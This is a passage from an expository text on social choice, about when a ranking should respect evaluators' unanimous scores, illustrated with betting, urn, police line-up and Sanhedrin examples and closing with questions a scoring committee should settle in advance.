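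*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, which requires both unanimous preference and a single belief that could justify everyone's preference. No such belief exists in the interview example, because A's chance of being bold would have to be above 60% to justify Interviewer 1's preference and below 40% to justify Interviewer 2's. If B were worth only 4 to each interviewer, a 50% chance would justify both preferences, and the unanimous choice of A would count even though the interviewers disagree about A.

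There are also defenses of the unrestricted principle. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two investors from betting against each other if both know that they simply have different beliefs and nobody else bears a cost. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who meets three conditions:

- The regulator doesn't object to trades between people with identical beliefs.
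- If the regulator doesn't object to several unrelated trades of this kind, they don't object to the combination.
- If the regulator doesn't object to a combination of two unrelated trades, they don't object to either trade alone.

The only policy that satisfies all three is to allow every trade.

These defenses are strongest when people bear the consequences of their own beliefs, whereas the consequences of interviewers' beliefs fall on the employer. But Duffie also points out that regulators can't easily distinguish trades based on different beliefs from trades with other motives, such as reducing risk. Scores present the same difficulty, since two 9s look the same whether or not the interviewers agree about the candidate. A rule that uses only scores therefore can't make an exception for spurious unanimity. The committee has to ask the interviewers for their reasons, or collect predictions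 and values separately.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make life easier for the poor. "Cynics" want only the first effect and "sentimentalists" only the second, but each group thinks the benefit outweighs the cost, so both support the bridge. This version is less convincing because adding up the values can still favor the bridge, as it does if the cynics value the two effects at 3 and −1 and the sentimentalists value them at −1 and 3. Reviewers often prefer the same paper for different reasons, and ignoring their agreement whenever this happens would discard most of it.

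### Private information

People can also agree on the same mistaken answer when none of them has reasoned badly. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls and see only their own. They then estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If 10% of the balls are white and each person puts their ball back, the possibilities are:

| Balls drawn | First person's estimate | Second person's estimate | Correct answer |
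|---|---|---|---|
| Black, black | 90% | 90% | Even |
| White, black | 10% | 90% | Odd |
| White, white | 10% | 10% | Even |

An observer who knows how the experiment works should be certain that the total is even when the estimates are 10% and 10%, and certain that it is odd when they are 10% and 90%. This violates weak dominance, but no other response makes full use of the evidence.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection, that the restricted Pareto condition can force society to respect a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. Mongin points out that the problem in the urn example disappears if the two people tell each other their estimates, because each can then work out which ball the other drew. For a panel, the natural solution is to let evaluators share their evidence before they give final scores. Quality scores also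 rarely resemble a question about odd and even numbers, where a second piece of evidence can reverse what the first one means.

### Errors that evaluators share

An observer may also doubt all the experts at once. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) compares a safe option worth 0 with a risky one that gains 1 in two states and loses 2 in a third. If every expert puts the chance of the third state at 20%, they all expect to gain 0.4 and prefer the risky option. A manager who considers the experts overconfident might put that chance at 40%, expect to lose 0.2, and choose the safe option. Respecting unanimity is more reasonable when the experts are credible.

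Sometimes the agreement itself is a reason for doubt. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment with eyewitnesses. It assumes the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before anyone testifies. In a fair line-up, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those every witness has a 90% chance of identifying the suspect, guilty or not.

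| Unanimous witnesses | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |

In a fair line-up, the chance that ten witnesses all identify the suspect is only 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.14%, even if the suspect is guilty. In a biased line-up, it is about 35%. Ten identifications therefore make it likely that the line-up was biased, in which case they are not evidence about guilt either way.

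These cases have different numbers of witnesses, so they don't directly violate the dominance axioms. Gunn and colleagues' second example does. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had 23 judges for most capital cases and acquitted a defendant whom they unanimously condemned. In the model, a judge votes to convict a guilty defendant 75% of the time and an innocent one 14% of the time, but 1% of trials are biased and produce a guilty vote from each judge 95% of the time. The probabilities of guilt are then:

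| Guilty votes out of 23 | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99% |
| 21 | 95% |
| 22 | 79% |
| 23 | 59% |

If a guilty vote counts as 1 and an innocent vote as 0, 23 guilty votes strictly dominate 20, but the defendant is much less likely to be guilty with 23 than with 20.

The size of this effect depends on uncertain assumptions. Gunn and colleagues chose the 95% figure arbitrarily, and they note that judges who talk to each other don't vote independently. They add that confidence can recover if biased evidence still contains some information. For example, if witnesses in a biased line-up identify guilty suspects 95% of the time and innocent ones 85% of the time, the probability of guilt falls to about 79% with ten witnesses but rises to about 97% with thirty.

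A shared error also doesn't always affect a ranking. If all the reviewers score every paper two points too high, the order stays the same. The order can change when the error favors particular papers, for instance because the reviewers recognize a famous author. Even then, marking papers down for unanimous praise would lower the scores of excellent papers along with overrated ones. Bias in the reviews isn't evidence that a paper is bad, so it is better to investigate the source of the bias, hide the authors' names or find new reviewers.

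### Differences of a tenth of a point

The strict-dominance axiom, as Barceló and colleagues define it, applies however small the difference in scores. Suppose four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 8, 8 and another 8, 8, 8, 8.1. The second paper must rank higher, even if the reviewer who gave the 8.1 would have given an 8 on another day.

This is weak evidence. Suppose each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the committee knows nothing else about the papers. The means differ by 0.025, and the error in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the second paper has only a 53% chance of being better. A published ranking that puts it ahead suggests more precision than the scores have.

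If there is only one place to fill, 53% is still better than a coin toss, and no reviewer preferred the first paper. If the committee doesn't need to separate the papers, it can round the means to the nearest half point and rank the rounded scores. Rounding can create ties but can't reverse an order, so the result still satisfies weak dominance. Some very small differences will still matter, because 7.74 rounds to 7.5 and 7.76 to 8.

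One way to try to avoid such cutoffs is to declare a tie whenever two means differ by less than 0.1, but these ties aren't transitive. If three papers have means of 8.00, 8.06 and 8.12, the second ties with both of the others, but the third beats the first.

### Questions to settle before adopting an axiom

A committee should answer these questions before it sees any scores, so that nobody can choose the answers to favor a particular alternative.

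1. *Are the scores opinions to be respected, or measurements?* Members of a club who vote on its logo are expressing tastes, and overruling a unanimous preference would be hard to justify. Engineers who estimate a bridge's strength can all be wrong. If the scores are measurements, the committee may use a model of the errors, but it should have evidence for that model from earlier scores.
2. *Do the evaluators share a scale?* If they do, permuted dominance is a reasonable test. If they don't, the committee should require only strong Pareto, which never compares one evaluator's score with another's.
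3. *Are the evaluators' errors independent?* If they discussed the alternatives or relied on the same misleading information, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The committee should decide in advance what would trigger a new review.
4. *Are ties acceptable?* If so, weak dominance together with weak Pareto may be enough, and the median is an option. If the committee needs a complete order, it should adopt the strict axiom and decide separately how to break ties between alternatives with identical scores.
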